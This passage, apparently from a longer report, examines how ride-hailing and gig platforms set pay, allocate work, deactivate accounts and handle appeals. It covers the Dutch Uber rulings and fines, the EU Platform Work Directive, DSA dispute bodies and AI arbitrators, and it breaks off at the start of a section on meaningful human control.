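In TaxiPoint's *Dynamic pricing helps make more trips happen, says Uber UK chief*, Uber's UK head, Andrew Brem, said that the company's share varies "from virtually zero to almost half" but quickly averages out. The average differs between drivers, however. In the Oxford data, only 46% of drivers kept, on average, at least the 75% of the fare they had received under the fixed commission. Uber also calculates its weekly figure differently from the researchers, because it deducts passenger promotions and third-party fees from its share. Drivers can use a weekly summary to see how they did overall, but not to judge the next offer.

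### The FairFare data from the United States

In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) collected similar data without access requests, through a web tool they built with a drivers' union in Colorado. Drivers link their Uber accounts to the tool through Argyle, a payroll data service that retrieves both the fare and the driver's pay. The researchers had first considered asking passengers to report their fares, but drivers warned that they could lose their accounts over complaints.

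The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. The average take rate was 30%. It peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024. During surge pricing, when Uber raises fares because demand is high, the most common take rate was 39%, compared with 27% at other times. Like the Oxford audit, this suggests that the company often keeps a larger share when customers pay more.

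The two averages are not directly comparable, because Calacci and colleagues removed rides on which Uber made a loss and the Oxford team kept them. In the example with five jobs, removing the loss-making job would raise the mean from 25% to 35%. Definitions also differ. Uber puts its average US service fee at around 20% and says that insurance, taxes and other third-party fees account for much of the gap between fares and drivers' pay.

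Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Other research, quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Accuse Uber of Using Opaque Algorithm To Dramatically Boost Its Profits* (2025), found that Uber's take rate had risen from about 32% to more than 42% by the end of 2024. Data from small groups of volunteers can reveal large differences between trips, but it is a weak basis for estimating a national average.

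Secrecy can also make drivers think that a platform takes more than it does. Before they saw their own data, the FairFare participants estimated the current take rate at 55%, when it was 33%. They considered 21% fair.

### What disclosure lets people check

Since February 2025, a Colorado law signed in June 2024 has required ride-hailing companies to show, on a single screen after each trip, what the customer paid and what the driver received. Organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the FairFare data had helped them negotiate the bill, but the researchers could not trace any particular provision to the data. A driver can use the two amounts to calculate the take rate, but cannot tell from them why either was high or low.

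Customers may not know whether anyone else would have paid the same price. Uber says it does not individualise rider fares in the United States, although it may use personal data such as recent activity to offer discounts. It adds that these practices may differ in other countries. Discounts can still lead to individual prices. If two riders are quoted $20 for the same trip and one receives a $4 promotion, that rider pays $16 and the other pays $20. Uber says promotions never raise the price. That is true relative to the $20 fare, but riders can't see whether the fare would be lower if nobody received promotions.

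Comparing fares on two phones would not show whether prices are individualised. According to Uber, even a small difference in how long the app takes to load can change the information used to set a price. Different fares could therefore result from individualised pricing or only from a change in conditions between the two requests.

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires a business, with some exceptions, to tell a customer when it has used an algorithm and personal data to set an individual price. The business need not disclose which data it used or whether the price is higher than other people's. A business that varied prices at random, without personal data, would not have to give this notice.

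| Information available | What it lets someone check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Price or pay shown in advance | Whether the final amount matches the offer | The amount on the other side of the transaction |
| Weekly average take rate | The platform's overall share of a driver's fares | Its share of any one trip |
| Fare and pay for each trip, as in Colorado | The take rate on each trip | The reasons for both amounts |
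| Notice that personal data affected the price, as in New York | Whether the business says it individualised the price | Which data mattered, and what others paid |
| Pooled access requests, as in the Oxford audit | Patterns across many drivers and years | The pricing formula and the drivers who did not take part |

None of these measures shows which inputs changed a price. An overseer with access to the software could test this by recalculating an offer with one input altered. Suppose the invented platform's software offers £5 to a courier who accepts 95% of jobs, but £6 when that figure alone is changed to 60%. Her high acceptance rate has lowered her pay. A reviewer who approved prices one at a time would see only the £5 offer.

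## How job allocation and deactivation hide the reasons for lost work

A worker's income depends on how many jobs she gets as well as on what each one pays. A platform can stop her work at once by deactivating her account, or reduce it gradually by ranking her below other workers. Deactivation has a date and usually comes with a message. A fall in ranking may have no clear date and come with no message, so she sees only that she is getting fewer jobs. Both can be based on the same records of accepted offers, ratings and suspected fraud.

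### How a matching system chooses a worker

The simplest way to allocate a job is to offer it to the nearest available worker. Uber instead uses what it calls batched matching, which pairs a group of nearby drivers with a group of passengers. Uber does this to keep waits short overall, even if some passengers don't get the nearest driver.

Suppose the invented courier platform pairs three couriers with two customers in this way. The table shows the travel times in minutes.

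| Courier | To customer 1 | To customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 |
| Carla | 6 | 4 |

The lowest possible total is six minutes, with Ana going to customer 1, Carla going to customer 2, and Ben getting no job. If Carla had been offline, the lowest total would have been eight minutes, with Ana going to customer 2 and Ben to customer 1. Ben therefore loses the job at customer 1 because Carla is close to customer 2. Nothing in his own record explains the loss, and he can't see where Carla is.

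The same calculation can include a penalty. If the platform adds two minutes to Ana's travel times because her fraud score is high, sending her and Carla counts as eight minutes. Sending Ben and Carla counts as seven, so Ben gets the job although Ana is closer. Ana now sees no offer, just as Ben did before, even though she lost the job because of a suspicion about her and he lost it because of where the other couriers were.

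### How one bad score leads to others

The scores used to allocate work also depend on the work a platform has already allocated. On the invented platform, the courier whose weak phone signal gave her a fraud score of 64 received 50 offers a week before the platform lowered her priority. She refused the five that required a long ride to the pick-up point. She now mostly sees jobs that higher-ranked couriers have turned down, and more of these have distant pick-ups. A further rule might lower her priority again if her acceptance rate fell below 75%.

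| Stage | Offers a week | Distant pick-ups, which she refuses | Jobs accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fraud score | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| After the first loss of priority | 30 | 9 | 21 | 70% |
| After the second loss of priority | 20 | 8 | 12 | 60% |

She has applied the same standard throughout, but her acceptance rate has fallen by 30 percentage points and her jobs by almost three quarters. Correcting the original error may no longer help her, because even if the supplier reduced her fraud score to 20, her acceptance rate would still be 60% and the second rule would keep her near the bottom of the list. A reviewer who opened her file then would find a harmless fraud score and an accurate acceptance rate.

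She could protect her acceptance rate by taking the distant jobs, but then she might deliver late and receive worse ratings. She could also accept them and cancel later, but a platform with a similar rule to Uber's might then suspect her of fraud. Uber's systems treated some drivers as suspected fraudsters for accepting trips that they did not intend to complete, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

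Bad ratings also do more damage when work is scarce. If a platform averages a worker's last N ratings and the worker receives j ratings a week, each rating counts for N/j weeks. With N = 100, a bad rating counts for just over two weeks for a courier who completes 45 rated jobs a week, but for more than eight weeks for one who completes 12. Averaging over a fixed period would not remove the disadvantage. Over four weeks, a single one-star rating among five-star ratings lowers the first courier's average by about 0.02 stars and the second's by about 0.08.

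Platforms have good reasons to use such measures. Customers wait longer when couriers refuse many offers, some workers commit fraud, and clients can learn about careless work from ratings. But a worwho deserved her low ranking and one who got it through a chain of errors can have identical records.

### Losing work without a date or a notice

*Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who stay on online marketplaces for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. On Taskrabbit, where clients hire people for local jobs, a worker's place in the search results depends on availability, location, price and "business factors". Upwork, a marketplace for freelance projects, calculates a Job Success Score that affects a freelancer's search ranking and chances of winning new projects. Both companies publish this general guidance, but a freelancer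 can't use it to find out why invitations stopped in a particular month.

Wang cites a 2019 study, done before the latest systems, in which Alex Wood and colleagues found that freelancers with poor ratings got less work because of how platforms rated and ranked them. Some kept their accounts but risked losing their livelihoods, so a count of closed accounts would miss them.

It is harder to establish how many workers face such systems. Wang also cites a 2026 survey by the European Labour Authority and Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Of 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries, 43% experienced a combination of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. The survey used a convenience sample of workers who were easy to reach, so the percentage may not hold for platform workers in general. It also did not measure how changes in ranking affect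 income.

A gradual decline in offers is difficult to detect, even for a worker who keeps careful notes. Suppose a platform reduces her offers by 5% each week, starting from 50 a week. After 20 weeks her weekly offers have fallen by 64%, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36, but the first cut removes only two or three. If offers arrive independently of one another, chance alone typically moves a weekly count of 50 by about seven (the square root of 50), so she could not distinguish the first cut from ordinary variation.

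A court might not consider a 5% reduction in one week significant, just as it might not for a small difference in pay per trip, but it would find a 64% loss hard to dismiss.

Wang lists several innocent explanations for an empty calendar, such as weaker demand, clients who want something else, or changes the worker made to her profile. To tell these apart from platform intervention, a reviewer would need records linking changes in ranking or eligibility to dates, job categories and the work available at the time. Suppose another courier's offers fell from 40 to 24 a week while the jobs available in his district fell from 800 to 600. His share of the jobs fell from 5% to 4%. At his old share he would have received 30 offers, so weaker demand explains ten of the 16 lost offers and his smaller share explains the other six. His share could have shrunk because his ranking fell or because more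 couriers were working in the district, so the reviewer would also need the number of couriers.

Customers write reviews, but the platform decides how much each one counts. A worker may therefore complain both that a review was unfair and that the platform let it affect her visibility for too long. Deleting the review would resolve both complaints for her, but the platform would still give other workers' old reviews the same weight.

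### The Dutch rulings of 2021

Drivers who lost their accounts had a specific event to challenge, and several sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They relied on the GDPR, including Article 22's rule against solely automated decisions. Within about two weeks in early 2021, the district court reached opposite conclusions about how Uber deactivated drivers.

On 24 February 2021, the Amsterdam court declared that Uber's decisions about alleged fraud and the resulting deactivations were solely automated, according to the ruling quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022). UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported that the court ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers. This was a default judgment because Uber had not defended the case, so it is weak evidence of how the company's process worked.

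Uber did defend the deactivation case that the court decided on 11 March. It said software looked for signs of fraud, a specialised team then investigated, and two of the team's employees had to agree before anyone lost an account. The court accepted this explanation as proof of meaningful human involvement, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. In a parallel case about information, it dismissed the claim about Uber's automatic matching of drivers and passengers, holding that the matching did not affect drivers significantly enough.

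Drivers for Ola, a competitor of Uber, were more successful. The court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) called this the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

### The Amsterdam Court of Appeal judgments of April 2023

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases. Metikoš's (2023) case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, and the English summaries in WageIndicator's *April 2023* show that the cases concerned different parts of the chain. WageIndicator is a foundation that publishes information on pay and labour law.

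| Case | Company | What the drivers wanted explained |
|---|---|---|
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793 | Uber | Batched matching, upfront pricing and average ratings |
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796 | Uber | Deactivation for alleged fraud |
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804 | Ola | The fraud probability score, the "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys |

All three depended on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The court held that this right covers only decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The drivers therefore had to show that each process met the conditions of Article 22(1) before they could learn how it worked. The court granted most of their requests, including the one about matching, disagreeing with the district court's view that matching affected drivers too little to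 qualify. It refused one driver's request.

In the deactivation case, Uber argued that at least one member of its risk team in Kraków had investigated every fraud signal by hand. The court found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than a symbolic act. According to WageIndicator, two facts counted against the company. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side before the deactivation. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

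The last paragraph of the same summary contradicts this account, because it describes all the cases as involving meaningful human intervention. That can't be correct if the court applied its own reading of Article 15(1)(h), because such intervention would have left the drivers with no right to the information it ordered Uber to provide. Eurofound and the law firm BDK Advokati also report that the court rejected Uber's reliance on human review.

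The two courts disagreed mainly about what Uber had to prove. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court looked for evidence that it could affect the outcome. Investigators who look only at the records that triggered an alert can't discover an innocent reason that lies outside them, such as a road closure that forced a detour. Uber could reply that trip records may establish fraud without a conversation with the driver. Figures on how many flagged drivers the team had cleared would have helped Uber, even if nobody had called those drivers.

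Uber and Ola also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Dutch law lets a company refuse access when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court held that refusing all information was neither, because the companies could disclose part of it and still protect their secrets. Metikoš reports that drivers were entitled to know the factors in a decision and their weights "at an aggregate level", in enough detail to understand the reasons for it. In the deactivation case, Uber also had to give the drivers the personal data behind the decision so that they could check whether the data were accurate and the processing lawful.

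Metikoš welcomes the required explanations but criticises their narrow scope. The court had relied partly on the English and French versions of the GDPR, which require the information "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. Metikoš thinks both versions can also be read to require explanations of other automated decisions. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation of a decision that was not solely automated.

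Under the court's reading, the 500 lower-priority couriers on the invented platform could demand the factors behind their scores if they had lost enough work. The 100 couriers whose cases a person really reviewed could not, even though they might lose their accounts. Oddly, a platform that improved its human review would owe its workers less explanation under this provision.

The judgments required Uber to give drivers information but not to give them their jobs back, and some drivers did not receive the information promptly. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The penalties were for withholding information and did not compensate the drivers for lost work.

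Other drivers had trouble even asking for their data. In December 2023 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), found that the request form in Uber's app took too many steps to reach and that the labels did not lead to it intuitively. Uber objected that no law or guidance limited the number of steps. The authority fined Uber €10 million in the same decision.

The 2023 judgments also left open whether Uber may allocate work automatically at all. WIE International, the group behind the 2026 collective action over drivers' pay, has asked the courts to decide this.

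### The 2026 fine for automated deactivation

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that, according to the Dutch authority, Uber has since stopped the practice.

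Uber is appealing the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021.

That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and PPC Land noted that the regulator had not published a total number of drivers. If an automated decision suspends a driver who is paid by the trip, and a four-day investigation then clears her, she has still lost four days' income.

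The fine and the appeal court's judgment concern different stages of the process. The regulator's finding on fraud covers the suspension that followed an automated alert. The court considered the permanent deactivation, where Uber said its Kraków team had intervened. Both could be right, because software may have suspended drivers on its own and employees may then have made the suspensions permanent without examining them properly.

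### What the Platform Work Directive requires

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's Platform Work Directive also covers decisions that software only supports, and it covers work allocation. Its Articles 9 to 11 apply to self-employed people as well as employees, with one important exception.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers which kinds of decisions their systems take or support. They must disclose the main parameters, their relative importance and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the result. They must also state the grounds for restricting, suspending or closing accounts. Workers must receive this information by their first working day, and again before changes that affect their working conditions. Workers' representatives are entitled to a fuller version.

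Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Staff who oversee the systems need suitable training and the authority to override decisions. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must act, which may mean changing the system or stopping its use. Article 10 also allows only a human to suspend or close an account.

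Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and to a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision. For the most serious decisions, the platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review and must receive a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

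These rules help a deactivated worker more than one whose ranking slowly falls.

| Protection | Account closed | Gradual fall in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Grounds for closing accounts | Main parameters and their importance |
| Decision by a human | Required | Required only if the harm is equivalent |
| Written reasons | Due by the day of closure | Due only if the effect is equivalent |
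| Explanation and review | Available for the closure | Available if the worker can identify a decision |

The demoted courier on the invented platform would learn from the general information that gaps in her signal can raise a fraud score and that the score affects her priority. This is an improvement, because she currently knows neither. But unless her loss of work counts as equivalent to a suspension, the platform doesn't have to tell her when it has applied the rule to her, so she has to suspect it and ask. Many people may not know that they can ask. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions.

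The regular evaluation could catch what she can't, because anyone who compared the 500 demoted couriers with the rest might notice that many of the 500 work among tall buildings or use old phones. But the directive does not specify a statistical method, and an evaluation limited to closed accounts would miss the pattern.

Requiring a human to decide also leaves room for disputes like the one over Kraków. An employee who approves every recommended closure has formally made the decisions. The directive's requirements of competence and authority count against such an arrangement, but a court may still have to establish what the employee did.

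Wang points out that Article 11 excludes workers who count as business users under the EU's Platform to Business Regulation. That regulation covers people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary, so it may include a self-employed cleaner who finds households through an app. It requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters and, with some exemptions, to handle complaints, but lets them withhold details that would help people manipulate the ranking. Two people with the same drop in bookings may therefore have different remedies if one is an employee and the other runs a business.

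Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so as of late November. Eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that the country would miss the deadline. The European Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. But a directive does not generally give a worker rights against a private company until national law implements it. A courier in Germany who loses her account therefore still has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. She may have to prove that no human really made the decision before she can find out why it was made.

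## Automated dispute resolution and appeals

When someone challenges an automated decision, software may handle the complaint too. Suppose the reviewer on the invented courier platform approves the deactivation of a courier with a fraud score of 83, and the courier appeals through the app. The appeal software confirms that the score is above 80 and rejects the appeal within seconds, without anyone having looked for a mistake.

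Software can do four different jobs in a dispute:

- Automated negotiation helps the parties reach their own agreement. In blind bidding, for example, each side enters a secret figure and the software settles the claim if the figures overlap. A buyer who would accept £40 and a seller who would pay £50 might settle at £45.
- Triage sorts complaints by type or urgency, sends them to the right place and rejects those that fail a formal test, such as a deadline.
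- A recommended outcome, such as a draft decision, takes effect only if a person accepts it.
- A binding decision takes effect without anyone's agreement, as when software takes a refund from a seller's balance. The loser may still be able to go to court.

The boundaries between triage, recommendations and binding decisions are not firm. Triage that permanently rejects a late complaint is a binding decision for the person who sent it, and a recommendation that reviewers always accept is also binding in effect.

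### Buyer-seller disputes on eBay and PayPal

The online marketplace eBay and the payment company PayPal handle many small disputes between strangers, and both have developed tools that resolve complaints without direct staff involvement. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2023) calls these tools highly successful.

Disputes on eBay and PayPal both start with negotiation. The buyer picks a reason from a menu, usually that the item never arrived or doesn't match its description. An eBay seller normally has three business days to offer a refund or another solution, after which the buyer can ask eBay to step in. On PayPal, the buyer and seller exchange messages, and either can turn the dispute into a formal claim within 20 days. If neither does, PayPal closes the dispute.

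| Stage | Who decides | On what record | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a case | Software checks whether the purchase qualifies | Payment details, dates and the buyer's reason | The buyer |
| Negotiation | The buyer and seller | Messages, photographs and offers | The buyer and seller |
| Claim | eBay or PayPal | Both sides' evidence, including parcel tracking | Possibly an employee |
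| Appeal, where available | eBay or PayPal again | The earlier file and any new evidence | Possibly an employee |

Under the rules, the company decides the claim, and it could use either an employee or a program to do so. An employee may therefore first review the claim when it is initially decided, on appeal, or never. Software can easily handle a claim about a missing parcel by checking the tracking number, but a claim that a coat is the wrong shade of blue is more likely to need someone to look at photographs.

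Without an automated process, small claims would often have no process at all. Suppose a buyer wants £20 back for a missing parcel. If an employee who costs £30 an hour spends half an hour on the case, the review costs £15, and a court case would cost far more. Software can decide the claim at any hour for almost no cost, and it applies the same rule to everyone. A quick decision that is occasionally wrong may be acceptable when the sum is small and the loser can still reach a person, but it is harder to accept when a courier's income depends on it.

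Tracking records can also mislead. If a driver leaves a parcel at number 12 instead of number 21, the record may still show a successful delivery. An employee who relies on that record will make the same mistake as the software, but the driver's photograph of the door could reveal the error.

### YouTube's Content ID

Content ID is YouTube's automated system for copyright claims. Rightsholders, such as record companies, supply reference copies of their works, and software compares new uploads with them. Most rightsholders respond to a match by taking a share of the video's advertising revenue, but they can also block the video or monitor its audience, as Laukemann explains in *Alternative Dispute Resolution and Artificial Intelligence*.

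It is then up to the uploader to object. Consider a music teacher whose video lesson includes 20 seconds of a well-known song.

| Stage | Who decides | On what record |
|---|---|---|
| Match | YouTube's software | The video and the reference copy |
| Claim | The rightsholder, often through a rule it chose in advance | The match |
| Dispute | The rightsholder | The match and the teacher's reasons |
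| Appeal | The rightsholder again | The same file and any further reasons |
| Formal removal request | YouTube processes the request, and a court can settle the dispute | Legal statements from both sides, then evidence in court |

The teacher is the first person who has to take part. When she disputes the claim, an employee of the rightsholder, her opponent, may read her reasons. Unless the case reaches a court, the copyright question may never be decided by anyone independent of both sides.

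If the rightsholder rejects the appeal and wants the video removed, it must make a formal legal request, and a knowingly false one can have legal consequences. The teacher can answer with a counter-notification, after which the rightsholder generally has to sue to keep the video offline. However, a successful removal request counts as a strike against her channel, so she may give up even if she has a good defence.

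The software can recognise the song, but it can't determine from the audio whether she has a licence or whether the law permits the quotation. Content ID lets her add this information in her objection, but the party that made the claim conducts the first two rounds of review. Other appeals go to a new judge, who sees only the original evidence.

### Why an appeal needs a different record as well as a different judge

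On the invented courier platform, 30 of the 100 couriers with scores of 80 or more are innocent. Suppose 20 of those 30 have faulty location records because a bug in the app logged signal gaps that never happened. The other 10 have accurate records that the model misclassified.

A reviewer who sees only the location records can find the 10 misreadings. In the other 20 cases, the records show suspicious gaps, and she has no reason to doubt them. A panel of five would face the same limit, so reviewing the same records can correct at most 10 of the 30 errors.

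| Who decides the appeal | Same location record | Independent evidence as well |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0 errors corrected | Up to 20 |
| A different judge | Up to 10 | Up to 30 |

The same model will normally give the same score if it receives the same record. With accurate data, it could clear the 20 couriers whose records were faulty, but it would still get the other 10 wrong. The platform needs both a different reviewer and independent evidence to correct all 30.

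Reviewers need evidence beyond the location record, because the 20 innocent couriers with faulty records look the same in it as the 70 who committed fraud. More leniency would not solve the problem. A reviewer who clears half of these 90 couriers at random will on average clear 10 innocent people and 35 fraudsters.

The limit of 10 assumes that the faults leave no trace in the record. If eight of the faulty records contained an impossible entry, such as a gap that ended before it began, a careful reviewer could clear 18 couriers. Without such entries, she would need other evidence, such as the time a restaurant handed over the food, the customer's confirmation or signals from other couriers' phones in the same street. A screenshot from the courier's app would add little if the app displays the same faulty log.

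The same limit applies to the first review. Earlier, a perfect reviewer could correct 30 of the platform's 180 errors. With only the location record, she could correct at most 10 of the 180, or about 6%.

Coglianese argues that government agencies could justify AI systems by testing them and showing that they work as intended. He compares this to a US agency fining a company for storing food at too high a temperature. The agency has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but it doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works. Such tests give a reason to trust automated records in general, because they can show that errors are rare, but they can't show whether a particular courier's record is wrong. A food company can likewise accept that thermometers generally work and still argue that the one used to check its food was broken.

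### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two ways to challenge decisions about their content or accounts. The first, in Article 20, is a free internal complaint system, which all but small platforms must offer. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions solely by automated means. This rule covers only complaints, so software may still remove a post on its own. Software may also propose the answer to a complaint if a staff member has a real part in the decision.

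Article 21 lets users take disputes to a certified body outside the platform. There were eleven such bodies by September 2026, all free for users, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. The platform pays the costs whichever side wins. It must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow the decision.

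In February 2026, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up more recent figures from the largest platforms' own reports.

| July to December 2025 | Cases decided | Decided against the platform |
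|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Outside dispute bodies | 7,770 | 85.5% |

Users choose which decisions to challenge, so these percentages do not measure the error rate of moderation as a whole. They also vary widely between companies. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of internal complaints, TikTok in 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5%. The total excludes another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search because their outcomes were not reported.

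The volume of complaints may be a weaker argument for automation than it seems. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints, the work would take about 3.8 million hours, or roughly 4,200 full-time employees over six months, spread across some of the world's largest companies. Checking every initial moderation decision by hand would take much more work.

Outside bodies may find against platforms more often because users bring them stronger cases, or because platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. Missing records could also explain much of the difference. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports about 3,000 decisions made with the content available and more than 7,000 "default" decisions made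 without it. If all the default decisions favoured users, platforms would have lost about 88% of the total.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had the same difficulty. In cases about restricted content that it expected the platform to supply, 66% of its decisions were based on missing information, and it decided nearly all of those in the complainant's favor. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in closer cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies.

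Ruling for the user when the platform withholds the record gives the platform a reason to share it, but does not establish that the original decision was wrong. If an outside body received no data from the invented platform and therefore cleared all 100 high-scoring couriers, it would clear the 70 who committed fraud along with the 30 who were innocent. Some bodies make no decision without a record. Dawn reported that Appeals Centre Europe had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube in its first months because YouTube had supplied no content.

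Even when a user wins, the platform may not change its decision. Eder and colleagues report that, in the User Rights data, the final result matched the body's recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. A platform that can ignore a ruling also has less reason to supply its records.

The bodies are free partly because they compete for users. Sullivan and colleagues trace Article 21 to an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made a provider's decisions more accurate. Complainants in the experiment paid a fee, refundable if they won, and the platform had to obey the ruling. Neither condition holds now. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from an industry partnership of platforms, argue that free access encourages quantity at the expense of quality. But a fee could deter people with good cases, especially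 if they expect the platform to ignore the result.

Appeals Centre Europe's caseload is growing quickly. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and 43,000 in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). In November the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* described the system as "operational and developing" and listed exchanging case information and implementing decisions among five problem areas.

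These rights would probably not help the demoted courier. They cover restrictions a platform imposes because of what users post or otherwise provide, not the order in which a dispatch system offers jobs. She would still have to rely on data protection law and the Platform Work Directive.

### AI arbitrators

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker, instead of a court, settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association and its international division began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025 (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Its use is voluntary and limited to two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to the law firm Aceris Law.

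The parties submit their arguments and evidence, which the software summarises. They then check the summaries and correct any misunderstandings. The software recommends an outcome in a draft award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final, binding award.

The parties check the summary before the draft is written, so they can correct a misreading before it affects the reasoning. A courier on the invented platform can't do this, because the model calculates her score without showing her how it interpreted the record. However, a correct summary of a false invoice is still misleading. The other party can submit documents that contradict the invoice, but it can't question a witness. Mondaq's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived* notes that the restriction to documents excludes cases that depend on witnesses' credibility.

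Human approval is worth little if the arbitrator does not check the draft against the original documents. As with Uber's team in Kraków, figures on how often the arbitrators change the result would help show whether their review is real. AAA-ICDR's announcement contains no such figures, but it describes plans to extend the service to other industries and higher-value claims. In May 2026 the service still covered only a narrow set of cases, according to KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026).

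### Chatbot support for gig workers

Workers on delivery and ride-hailing platforms often have to use automated support. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in and around Delhi and Bengaluru, as well as 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates.

All the workers brought up chat support, and it seemed to be the feature they used most. It worked well for urgent problems during a job, such as cancelling an order or contacting a customer, but badly for disputes about pay, penalties and deactivation. Workers complained that these disputes got inadequate answers, no reasons and no deadline for a resolution. One worker said that the chatbot "only responds based on the data fed into it".

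That complaint closely matches the shared-record problem. One worker sent the required selfie in the company T-shirt but still received a penalty for not wearing it. A person who opens the photograph can see the shirt, but a chatbot that can read only the penalty record will confirm that the worker broke the rule. Losses can be serious for people on low incomes. One interviewee described a delivery worker who lost 3,200 rupees, possibly a large part of a week's earnings, after a single customer complaint.

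Several interviewees said that platforms had relied more on chatbots since the COVID-19 pandemic, when they sharply cut the local staff whom workers could previously approach. Workers wanted to speak to a person and get an answer by a deadline. Many interviewees from the second group proposed a tiered system in which chatbots would pass complex cases to human agents. With only 16 workers, the study can't show how common these problems are. It also didn't compare complaints that chatbots handled with similar ones that people handled, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from automation and how much from company policy.

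Escalating an appeal to a person helps only if that person can change the result. Newsreel Asia's *Algorithms Now Decide Wages, Work, Punishment in India's App Economy* reports on a study in which Amazon workers in India described the company's complaint app as a dead end. When they turned to their managers, the managers said that the algorithm had made the decision and that they could not override it.

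## Human control as responsiveness to human reasons

A person can take part in an automated process without controlling it, like the Amazon managers in India who said they could not override the algorithm. A system meets the standard of meaningful human control when its behaviour is sufficiently governed by human reasons and can be traced to responsible people. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Philosophers later developed it into a general theory that can also apply to software that ranks couriers.

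### The origin in the debate on autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the organisation with putting human control at the centre of the discussion.

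The UK government had promised that weapon systems would "always be under human control". Yet its Ministry of Defence had also written that it would be only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system applied the laws of war properly. Article 36 replied that the promise was too vague. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, a person sets some parameters of the mission, and the organisation did not consider that sufficient. It demanded control over each individual attack, with at least three elements:

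- Information: the people responsible know the target area, why the system suggested a target, and what the weapon will do there.
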